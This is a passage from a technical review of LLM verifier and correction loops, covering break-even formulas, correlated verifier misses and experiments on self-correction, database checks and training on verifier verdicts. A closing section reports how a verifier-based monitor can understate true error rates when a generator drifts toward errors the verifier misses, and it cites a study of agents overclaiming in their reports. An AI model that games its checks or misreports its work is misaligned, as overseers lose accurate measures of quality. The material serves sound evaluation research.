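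The rise in recall from 7% to 77% or 86% does not measure progress in verifiers, because the generator, errors, evidence, prompt and unit of counting also changed between those tests. Niwa and colleagues' scores for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 do not measure it either, because they include no recall for refuted claims. The studies also rarely test closed-book verification with recent models, so they do not show how much recall has risen for verifiers given no source.

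Rerunning ReaLMistake on a current model would show how well that model finds the mistakes of GPT-4 and Llama 2, provided it had not seen the labels in training. Anyone could do this with the same four prompts, because Kamoi and colleagues published the responses, labels and evaluation code.

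## Predicting what a correction loop will gain

In a correction loop, the generator revises whatever the verifier flags. A revision can fix an error, but it can also introduce one into a correct claim that the verifier flagged by mistake. A builder who has measured how often each happens can estimate whether the loop will help.

### Four rates and one formula

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive the formula for a loop that corrects scientific facts, but it applies to any verifier. Let e₀ be the share of claims that are wrong before the loop and e₁ the share afterwards. Four rates connect them:

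- r is recall.
- p is the repair rate, the share of correctly flagged errors that the revision makes right.
- f is the false-alarm rate.
- b is the break rate, the share of wrongly flagged claims that the revision makes wrong.

A claim can end up wrong in two ways. Either it started wrong and the loop failed to detect and repair it, or it started correct and the loop flagged and broke it. Adding the two gives the error rate after one round:

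e₁ = e₀(1 − r·p) + (1 − e₀)·f·b

Suppose r is 0.6, p is 0.9, f is 0.05 and b is 0.2. The table shows 10,000 claims going through the same loop, first from a generator that gets 5% of claims wrong and then from one that gets 1% wrong.

| | 5% wrong at the start | 1% wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims before | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong claims the verifier flags | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong claims the revision repairs | 270 | 54 |
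| Correct claims the verifier flags | 475 | 495 |
| Correct claims the revision breaks | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong claims after | 325 (3.25%) | 145 (1.45%) |

The loop removes about a third of the first generator's errors but increases the second's by nearly half. It makes about the same number of correct claims wrong in both cases, but the second generator, which is more accurate, has far fewer errors to repair.

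The effect on whole answers can be larger. If an answer contains 40 claims and errors are independent, its chance of having no errors is (1 − e)⁴⁰. The loop raises that chance from about 13% to 27% for the first generator but lowers it from 67% to 56% for the second. If errors cluster in a few answers, more answers will be error-free than these figures suggest.

### The break-even error rate

The loop reduces errors only if it repairs more claims than it breaks:

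e₀·r·p > (1 − e₀)·f·b

The two sides are equal at the break-even error rate:

break-even rate = f·b ÷ (r·p + f·b) = 0.01 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8%

A generator gains from the loop if its error rate is above this level and loses if it is below. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reaches the same condition using two rates, the share of wrong outputs that a step corrects (here r·p) and the share of correct outputs that it corrupts (f·b). The first rate must be more than 3 times the second when 25% of outputs are wrong, more than 19 times when 5% are wrong, and more than 99 times when 1% are wrong. So at a 5% error rate, a loop that breaks more than 1 in 19 correct claims can't help, even if it repairs every error.

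Break-even rates vary widely between real systems. In tests on financial questions, *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) reports that a generic check-and-revise prompt recovered 8.1% of the requirements the answers had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had met. Break-even for that prompt is therefore 45%. For the best system in the comparison, the rates were 14.6% and 2.1%, and break-even was 13%.

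The best way to improve a loop depends on the generator's error rate. The next table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time in the first example.

| Change to the loop | Error rate from 5% | Error rate from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 1.45% |
| Raise recall from 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.35% | 1.27% |
| Raise the repair rate from 0.9 to 1 | 2.95% | 1.39% |
| Halve the false-alarm rate to 0.025 | 2.78% | 0.96% |

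Higher recall helps most when 5% of claims are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, the loop is barely worth running, and only with the lower false-alarm rate. A builder who switches to a generator that makes fewer errors should therefore consider a stricter threshold for flagging claims, even though it lowers recall.

To measure the repair and break rates, people have to check flagged claims before and after revision. The break rate is often the least certain of the four, because a small test produces few false alarms. If the revision breaks 10 of 50 wrongly flagged claims, the 95% Wilson interval for b is 11% to 33%. With the other rates unchanged, the break-even error rate could be from 1.0% to 3.0%, so this test would not be enough to tell whether a generator with 2% errors would benefit.

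Rates measured on one set of tasks can also give poor predictions for another. Reitich predicted how accurately a model would solve arithmetic problems after seeing another model's worked solution. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when both sets of problems had the same mix of difficulty levels, and by 7.1 points when the new set contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the latter error to 3.8 points. For factual answers, a builder could measure the rates separately for well-known and obscure subjects.

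### Running more rounds

Further rounds can catch errors the verifier missed earlier. A verifier with a recall of 0.6 misses 40% of errors in the first round. After three rounds, 6.4% of errors remain undetected (0.4³) if its misses are independent from round to round, but 40% remain if it misses the same errors each time.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the cases in between by giving each error its own probability of being missed in a check. The errors that remain after early checks tend to be the ones the verifier is most likely to miss, so each further check finds a smaller share of what is left. The middle column below uses Han's formula with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same error.

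| Rounds | Undetected, independent misses | Undetected, correlation of 0.3 | Undetected, same misses every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 23% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9% | 40% |

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but experiments with real models suggest that repeated verdicts are far from independent. In Park and colleagues' test, repeated runs kept missing the same flaws. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each, with identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

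An average recall can also hide errors that a verifier almost never catches. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted one of four invented promises into each of 50 customer-service replies. A 14-billion-parameter model flagged one of the promises every time it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in their 42 combined appearances, for an overall recall of 18%. If every promise had an 18% chance of being flagged in each round, three independent rounds would find 45% of them. Using each promise's own detection rate instead, three rounds would find only 22%.

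A builder can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on a set of known errors. If m is the share it misses in a single run, Han's estimate is:

correlation = (share missed both times − m²) ÷ (m(1 − m))

For example, if the verifier misses 40% of errors in each run and 23% in both, the correlation is (0.23 − 0.16) ÷ 0.24, or about 0.3. If the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks. But different models can still make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. Together, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

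More rounds also give the loop more chances to break correct claims. If all four rates stay the same, the error rate moves towards the break-even rate, whether it starts above or below it. Each round of the example loop closes 55% (r·p + f·b) of the remaining gap.

| Rounds | Starting at 5% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25% | 1.45% |
| 2 | 2.46% | 1.65% |
| 3 | 2.11% | 1.74% |
| Limit | 1.82% | 1.82% |

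Even at the limit, a 40-claim answer would have only a 48% chance of containing no errors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this pattern in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it by asking models the same question again for five rounds. The curves they predicted from rates estimated in one round closely matched the measured accuracy. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are now old and reconsidered every answer without a separate verifier.

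The limit is too optimistic if the verifier keeps missing the same errors. In the 5% case, the 40% of errors that it never flags amount to 2% of all claims, so the error rate could not fall below 2% even if the loop introduced no new errors. A sensible default is to run one round and add a second only if it uses new evidence or a different verifier.

### A loop that looks facts up in databases

Polat and colleagues measured the rates in a correction loop that uses a conventional program as its verifier. They gave 528 prompts about chemistry and materials to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The answers contained facts such as molecular formulas, crystal symmetry groups, and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements).

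The program extracts a name and a value from the model's text and looks the value up in databases such as PubChem. A formula must match exactly, while a formation energy can differ by up to a set tolerance. If the check fails, the program gives the model the database value and prompts it to answer again.

The results differed sharply between formulas and formation energies. The error rates cover only answers from which the program could extract a value.

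| | Formulas | Formation energies |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before | 22% | 31% |
| Error rate after | 4% | 24% |
| Recall on fixed text | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Recall in the loop | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 86 | 45 |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 6 | 18 |

Repair worked in 80% to 97% of flagged cases, whatever the type of fact. Recall varied much more, from 0.19 for formation energies to 0.82 for formulas, and reached 0.94 only when Polat and colleagues added a second detector. They conclude that detection limits the loop. For example, Qwen3-235B got 59% of formation energies wrong, but the verifier flagged none of its 57 errors, and the loop brought no significant improvement. On formulas, where the verifier could find the errors, the same model's error rate fell from 46% to 1%.

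Recall was lower in the loop because the model wrote a new answer, whereas on fixed text the verifier checks claims that a model has already made. The new answer may leave out the value, put it too far from the compound's name, or give it in a form that the program cannot read. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote formulas with subscript characters, which the program could not parse. Recall fell to about zero, and the model's 50% error rate did not improve.

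For formulas, the recall in the loop and a repair rate of 0.97 give a predicted final error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Using the recall on fixed text instead gives 2.4%. Both predictions leave out the few correct answers that the loop broke.

The identity fits formation energies less well. The verifier's recall was 0.19, so perfect repair of the errors it flagged would reduce the error rate only from 31% to 25%, yet Polat and colleagues report 24%. The verifier flagged about 22 of 116 errors, but 45 wrong answers became right. Some answers probably changed without being flagged, because the study compares one original run with the majority result of three new runs. Rerunning the models the same way without the verifier would show how much of the improvement came from the loop.

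The second detector asked whether a model's answers agreed across eight samples. It raised recall on formation energies from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve, for two reasons:

- It flagged almost everything. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of all answers and also 94% of the correct ones, with a precision of 28%.
- It did not supply the right value. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

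The identity shows how these problems can cancel the benefit of the extra recall. Suppose 28% of answers are wrong, the detector flags 94% of wrong answers and 94% of correct ones, and revision repairs 46% of the flagged wrong answers. The loop would then repair about 12% of all answers, but it would lose that gain if revision broke 18% of the flagged correct answers.

Self-critique without tools did worse still. When the models reviewed and revised their own answers, the error rate for formation energies rose from 31% to 38%, with 35 answers fixed and 55 broken. A model that never learned a value cannot supply it by reconsidering, but it can replace a correct value with a wrong one. These counts imply that self-critique breaks even at an initial error rate of roughly 42%, so 31% was too low for it to help.

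The database loop can also make correct answers wrong. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each initially gave correct values for all 35 physical constants. After the loop, Claude Sonnet 5 had one value wrong (97% accuracy) and GPT-5.5 had two wrong (94%). These losses were not statistically significant, but each followed a false alarm.

### What carries over to LLM verifiers

The formula also applies to an LLM verifier, but the repair rate may be lower. Polat and colleagues' program returns the correct value with each flag. An LLM verifier may flag a claim without correcting it, or suggest a replacement that is also wrong.

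Their study also tested a recent LLM judge without tools on the original answers. It caught 71% of wrong formulas with a precision of 86%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The database program caught 92% of them, but its precision of 51% implies a false-alarm rate of about 24%. The judge caught only 53% of wrong formation energies and 38% of wrong crystal symmetry groups.

How much the judge would help in a loop depends on what the generator receives with each flag. Suppose the judge checks formulas with an initial error rate of 22% and a break rate of 0.2. If a source supplies the right value and the repair rate is 0.97, the error rate falls to about 7%. If the generator gets only the flag and the repair rate is 0.46, the error rate falls to about 15%. A builder can therefore reduce errors much further by having the verifier send the generator the passage that contradicts the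 claim.

False alarms also vary in how much damage they do. The database program raised many, but they led the model to replace only 6 correct formulas with wrong ones, presumably because the value it received usually confirmed its answer. But a generator that readily accepts corrections will also accept bad ones. Polat and colleagues found that 107 of 116 apparent errors in band gaps, a property of semiconductors, were correct experimental values. They looked wrong because the database listed calculated values, which run lower. A loop that enforced the database values would have made nearly all of those correct answers wrong. An LLM verifier could do similar harm if it retrieved an outdated page or a page about another person with the same name.

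Other material in the prompt can also raise the break rate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

The formula assumes that revision does not change unflagged claims. This is easy to ensure if a program replaces only the flagged words, but a generator that rewrites the whole answer may change other details. If it made 0.5% of unflagged correct claims wrong, the error rate in the first example would end at 3.7% instead of 3.25%, losing a quarter of the gain. Revision can also add or delete claims, so a builder should recheck the whole revised answer.

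An LLM verifier should lose less recall to unusual formatting than Polat and colleagues' program did. If it checks a finished answer, its first-round recall should match its recall on similar fixed text. In later rounds it checks revised text that still contains errors it missed earlier, so the builder needs to measure recall again inside the loop.

A lower error rate across claims may not improve the part of an answer that users need. In 52 tasks that required a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a chemical formula, final answers were 83% accurate before the original loop and 80% after it, an insignificant difference. An audit found that 203 of 205 flags were on claims that didn't affect the answer. When Polat and colleagues also checked the calculated result, accuracy rose to 90%. A builder can apply the prediction formula separately to the claims that directly answer the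 user's question, using rates measured on those claims.

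## What correction loops have done in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested correction loops on mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Some loops raised accuracy substantially and others lowered it. Much of the difference depends on who or what decides that an answer is wrong.

### Loops without outside feedback

Early papers reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of those papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the model could not then change it to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds, both with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop.

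| Model | Questions | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Facts, closed-book | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | Facts, closed-book | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

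Without the help, accuracy fell in every row. The factual rows are the weakest evidence, because they cover only 100 questions. GPT-3.5 did worst on the common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

Even the gains in the fourth column are weak evidence of correction, because the common-sense questions have five options. A model that picked an untried option at random each time it learned that its answer was wrong would fix half of its errors in two rounds. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

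Huang and colleagues also compared loops with simpler ways of using the same effort. Three copies of ChatGPT debated school mathematics problems for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, and got 83.0% of the problems right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right. In a writing task with set constraints, a published loop had looked useful because its review prompt described the task better than the first prompt did. With a fuller first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and the loop lowered the score to 75.1.

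*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey led by Ryo Kamoi, separates the question of whether a model can correct itself using only its own abilities from whether outside information, such as web search results or the output of running code, can improve on the best first answer the model could have given. For factual answers, a fair test of a correction loop that searches the web would compare it with a generator that could search before answering.

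A loop can fail because the model does not find the error or because it cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words, and labelled the first wrong step in each. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding that step, and was right 52.9% of the time with its best prompt.

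In one experiment, researchers told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it continue from the step before it. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step fixed 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped considerably, though most wrong answers stayed wrong.

The procedure also made up to 11% of right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues found that restarting corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. They calculated that at these rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Restarting would raise accuracy only if more than about 13% of the initial answers were wrong. That threshold is uncertain because the 6.7% comes from only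 3 of 45 answers, and its 95% interval puts the threshold between 5% and 29%.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, find mistakes much better than GPT-4 did. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran the test by Tyen and colleagues in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* and measured how often each model named the first wrong step.

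| Puzzle | GPT-4 | Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17% | 15% | 38% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 57% | 77% | 83% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 76% | 76% | 91% |
| Tracking objects | 62% | 83% | 84% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 3% | 51% | 64% |

The two Qwen3 versions are the same size, so they are the fairest comparison. The reasoning version scored much higher on three puzzles and about the same on the other two. Tyen and colleagues had estimated from simulations that restarting helps on most of these puzzles when the error is located correctly 60% to 70% of the time. By that standard, o3 would be accurate enough on all five.

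Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models detect a mistake while still reasoning. They took correct reasoning by nine open models and inserted one bad step, such as a faulty calculation or an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued from that step, eight times per case. In most cases, more than half the continuations still reached the right answer, although some insertions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning removed phrases of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and accuracy fell.

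In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui found that ordinary models have a blind spot for errors in their own replies, but that it was small in reasoning models and reversed in some. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with reasoning turned off and 84% with it on. Adding the word "Wait" with reasoning off raised the 12% to 87%, so the model already had the ability to correct itself but wasn't using it.

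Tsui traces this to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two large collections of reasoning, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui also found a direction in two small models' internal states that separates "I wrote this" from "the user wrote this". Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's internal states along this direction during school mathematics problems raised its success rate from 2% to 31%, compared with 65% when the error was actually in the user's message.

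None of these methods gives a model a fact it never learned. Von Recum and colleagues tested easier errors, because they used only problems that every model had already solved. When a model doesn't know the fact, making it doubt its answer more may lead it to change a correct detail.

### When the generator judges its own answers

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (February 2026) tested a complete correction loop on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in mathematics, science and common sense one step at a time, then judged its own answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first bad step and started again from the step before. The loop repeated until the model accepted an answer or ran out of attempts.

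The table gives the results for a single verdict and for three ways of combining nine. Its last column is the break-even error rate.

| Restart if | Recall | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is negative | 68% | 33% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 64% |
| Any of nine is negative | 95% | 69% | 8.1% | 21.4% | 73% |
| Most of nine are negative | 70% | 30% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 67% |
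| All nine are negative | 35% | 5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 63% |

Whether a rule fixes more answers than it breaks depends on how many were wrong at the start, because the paper reports fixes as a share of initially wrong answers and breaks as a share of initially right ones. The paper concludes that every rule breaks more answers than it fixes, but if 70% of answers were wrong at the start, three of the four rules would fix slightly more than they broke. With an accurate generator, the paper's conclusion understates the problem. At a starting error rate of 5%, correction at the single-verdict rates would fix about 3 answers in 1,000 and break about 104.

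The models also struggled to correct the errors they detected. With a single verdict, they flagged 68% of their wrong answers but fixed only 6%. When the correct answers were used to decide which solutions to restart, the same method raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step answers. Part of that gain came from better first answers. The loop could also keep trying until it reached the right answer, much like the guesser on the common-sense questions, and the paper leaves open whether this is correction or just repeated sampling.

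Discarding revisions in two situations made the self-judging loop useful. The original loop changed 51% of right answers to wrong ones when the model judged an answer wrong but then could not find a bad step, and 77% when it ran out of attempts. The improved version returns the original answer in both situations. It fixed more answers than it broke at nearly every iteration, and it beat two earlier self-correction methods for seven of the eight models.

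A loop for factual answers could adopt the same rule. If the verifier marks an answer wrong but cannot identify the wrong words, or still marks it wrong after the last revision, keeping the original text is probably safer. Nobody has measured how well this works for dates and names.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

Some of the best recent results come from loops with a conventional program as the verifier, as in the chemistry study that looked formulas up in databases. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, apply the idea to algebra while the model is still writing:

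1. A program picks out each equation as soon as the model completes it.
2. An algebra system calculates both sides, using sample values for any unknowns.
3. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after that step. It adds a short note saying that the line is wrong and giving the two values.
4. The model continues from the note. The program can interrupt it up to three times per problem.

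The researchers ran three open models five times on each of 2,700 problems, with and without the checker.

| Model | Correct without the checker | Correct with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on the answers the checker flagged and stayed about the same on the rest. For Qwen3 30B, most of the gain came from problems it solved on some attempts and failed on others, which fits the idea that the checker helps a model do what it can already do.

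The gains were limited because the checker found a bad equation in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and only 21% to 51% of those became right. The second range comes from comparing separate runs of the same problem, so it includes some answers that would have changed anyway.

The checker also interrupted right answers. It flagged at least 53% of Qwen3 30B's answers, so even if it caught 72% of the wrong ones, it must also have flagged about four in ten of the right ones. Accuracy still rose, presumably because the note does little harm to an answer that was on course to be right. The note reports a discrepancy in one line without proposing an answer, so the model can redo that line and continue. In the formula for predicting a loop's gain, the false-alarm rate was high, but the break rate must have been low.

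For factual answers, the equivalent would be to send the generator the conflicting passage and have it determine whether the conflict is real. But retrieved evidence is less reliable than the algebra system, which is nearly always right about whether the two sides of an equation are equal.

### A loop on long answers

Long answers to open questions are closer to what most verifiers check. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a correction loop for such answers, built from errors that experts had marked.

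Sachdeva and colleagues took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and paired each question's top-voted reply with an answer by GPT-4. Specialists in seven fields, from physics to law, read 698 pairs and marked about 1,800 passages that had one of five kinds of problem: a false assumption in the question, a factual error, irrelevant material, missing information, or an unhelpful example or link. The specialists preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. The Reddit and GPT-4 answers both did well on facts and badly on completeness, so the researchers trained their feedback model to find missing information, not factual errors.

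The feedback model, a version of Llama 2 13B, labels each sentence complete or incomplete and explains what is missing. It invented web references in about 20% of the test cases, so the researchers had it produce 20 versions of its feedback and kept the one that agreed best with the others. This halved the number of invented references.

They compared the sentences it flagged with those the experts had marked.

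| Feedback from | Same sentence | Neighbouring sentence | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 25% | 12% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B, untrained | 24% | 8% | 69% |

Training clearly helped, but the trained model still picked the right sentence only 37% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 51 answers, which would give a 95% interval of 25% to 51%. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate.

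A second Llama 2 model then rewrote the answers. The researchers scored the results with TIGERScore, a small model trained to mark errors without consulting a source. They used their own test answers and two larger collections, ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) and ELI5 (older questions from the same forum). The table shows the share of answers in which TIGERScore found an error.

| Version of the answer | Expert-marked set | ASQA | ELI5 |
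|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
| Written from scratch by Llama 2 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.6% |
| Rewritten, with a request to improve it | 1.3% | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| Rewritten, with a request to make it more complete and accurate | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Rewritten with the feedback model's comments | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten with the experts' comments | 2.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

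Sachdeva and colleagues report that their model's feedback worked better than the experts'. Across three runs of 51 answers each, one answer (0.7%) still had an error after the model's feedback, four (2.6%) did after the experts' feedback, and two did after a bare request to improve the answer. These counts are too small to rank the kinds of feedback.

The larger collections are more informative. Most of the improvement there did not depend on finding the error, which helps explain how the rewritten answers improved so much when the feedback so often pointed to the wrong place. On both ASQA and ELI5, the general request for a more complete and accurate answer achieved almost nine tenths of the reduction that the detailed feedback did. On ELI5, replacing the forum replies with new answers by Llama 2 alone more than halved the share with errors.

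Imprecise feedback can still be useful. A comment attached to the neighbouring sentence usually concerns the same point, and a model that rewrites the whole answer can put the missing information wherever it belongs. False alarms about missing information also do less harm than false alarms in fact-checking, because they only add an unneeded detail, while wrongly calling a date false may cause the rewrite to lose a correct date.

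In comparisons of about 50 answers from each collection, annotators preferred the rewritten answer 92% of the time on the expert-marked set, 60% on ASQA and 100% on ELI5. They were asked to consider factual precision, but the new details were not checked against sources. A fuller answer contains more claims, each of which could be wrong, and TIGERScore has to judge them closed-book. The experiment is good evidence that a loop can make answers more complete, but it does not show whether the loop made them more accurate.

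### Training the generator on a verifier's verdicts

The corrected answers from a loop can be used to train the generator so that it needs less correction next time. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested this on a common money-saving arrangement. A cheap model answers every question, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. The questions were mathematics problems with known solutions, which the researchers used for scoring but hid from the verifier.

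They first measured miss rates without any training.

| Problems | Generator | Verifier | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5 0.5B | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% to 66% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 32% to 53% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 9% | 4% to 17% |
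| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 | 5% | 2% to 12% |

With the verifier fixed, the miss rate rose as the generator grew, then levelled off between 7 and 32 billion parameters. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers reject fewer of a stronger generator's wrong answers. The rise may even have outweighed the benefit of using a better generator. The generators gave between about 70 and 170 wrong answers per 300 problems. If the smallest generator gave about 170 and the 14-billion-parameter one about 70, the number of wrong answers that got past the verifier rose from about 20 to about 38.

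A stronger verifier, GPT-4.1, solved most of this problem, but it sent nearly half of the hard questions to the expensive model. Of 200 answers to these questions, 78 (39%) were wrong. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, about 74 of them wrong and about 18 correct, for a precision of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Rajput and colleagues describe this as gaining recall by rejecting too much. That is only partly fair, because even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of the answers, and most of the questions sent to the expensive model were ones the generator had answered wrongly.

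In each round of the training experiment, the researchers collected the answers that the verifier had rejected and trained the generator on the stronger model's replacements. They tried generators of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and three models as the source of replacements, and every combination made the generator worse. With continued training, its error rate rose towards 100% as it lost the ability to write answers in the expected format. The researchers attribute this to the rejected questions being the hardest ones and the replacements being written in an unfamiliar style.

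That does not rule out all training on corrections. Tsui's fine-tuning on examples of corrected mistakes made a model of similar size better at correcting itself, so the choice of examples probably matters a lot. Rajput and colleagues tested only mathematics, using one simple recipe and a single training run per setting, and they name long factual answers as the main open question.

Even training that worked would have a limit, because the generator gets corrections only for errors that the verifier catches. Suppose a generator gets 10% of claims wrong and the verifier's recall is 70%. Seven percentage points of the errors can become training examples and three cannot. If training removed all of the first kind and none of the second, the error rate would settle at:

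remaining error rate = initial error rate × miss rate = 10% × 0.3 = 3%

The only errors left in the trained generator's answers would then be ones the verifier misses, so the verifier's recall on those answers would be zero. Recall measured before training would no longer apply.

A generator that learns from the errors a verifier catches may also stop making some of the errors the verifier misses. Rajput and colleagues could study this only in a simulation, with a simple classifier in place of the generator, because their real generators never improved. The formula predicted that 33% of delivered answers would stay wrong, but only 25% did. When the generator also trained on accepted answers, 30% stayed wrong, because it was learning from mistakes the verifier had approved.

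Using four verifiers with independent weaknesses, and rejecting an answer if any of them objected, lowered the 25% to 14% but took four times as much checking. Checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth, and training on the errors found, lowered it only to 22%. Combining real verifiers would help less if they make the same mistakes, as LLM judges tend to.

### Watching a loop through its own verifier

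The system's own measurements did not show that the 7-billion-parameter generator was getting worse. Rajput and colleagues had the verifier estimate the error rate of the answers that users would receive. The estimate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true rate would have stayed at about 13%.

The method largely determined the estimate, which is the share of delivered answers that the verifier rejects on a second reading. The verifier has already accepted every generator answer that reaches users, and it gives the same verdict when it rereads the same text. It can therefore reject only the stronger model's replacements, which it has not checked before. Answers with errors that the verifier cannot detect are counted as correct, however many there are.

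The share of answers that the verifier rejects is not a reliable measure of quality. It may fall because the generator makes fewer errors or because it now makes errors the verifier misses, and the verifier's output looks the same in both cases. This also applies to a loop that revises text without training any model. If a team reports the flags that remain after revision as the error rate, that figure will fall whenever the revisions satisfy the verifier, whether or not the claims become true.

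To see the difference, someone has to check a random sample of the delivered answers without using the verifier. A sample of 200 would usually be enough to catch a change like this one, because a true error rate of 14% would typically give a 95% interval of 10% to 19%, and a rate of 32% would give 26% to 39%. The team should repeat the audit after any change to the generator, the verifier or the training data, and keep the audited answers out of training so that they can be reused as a test.
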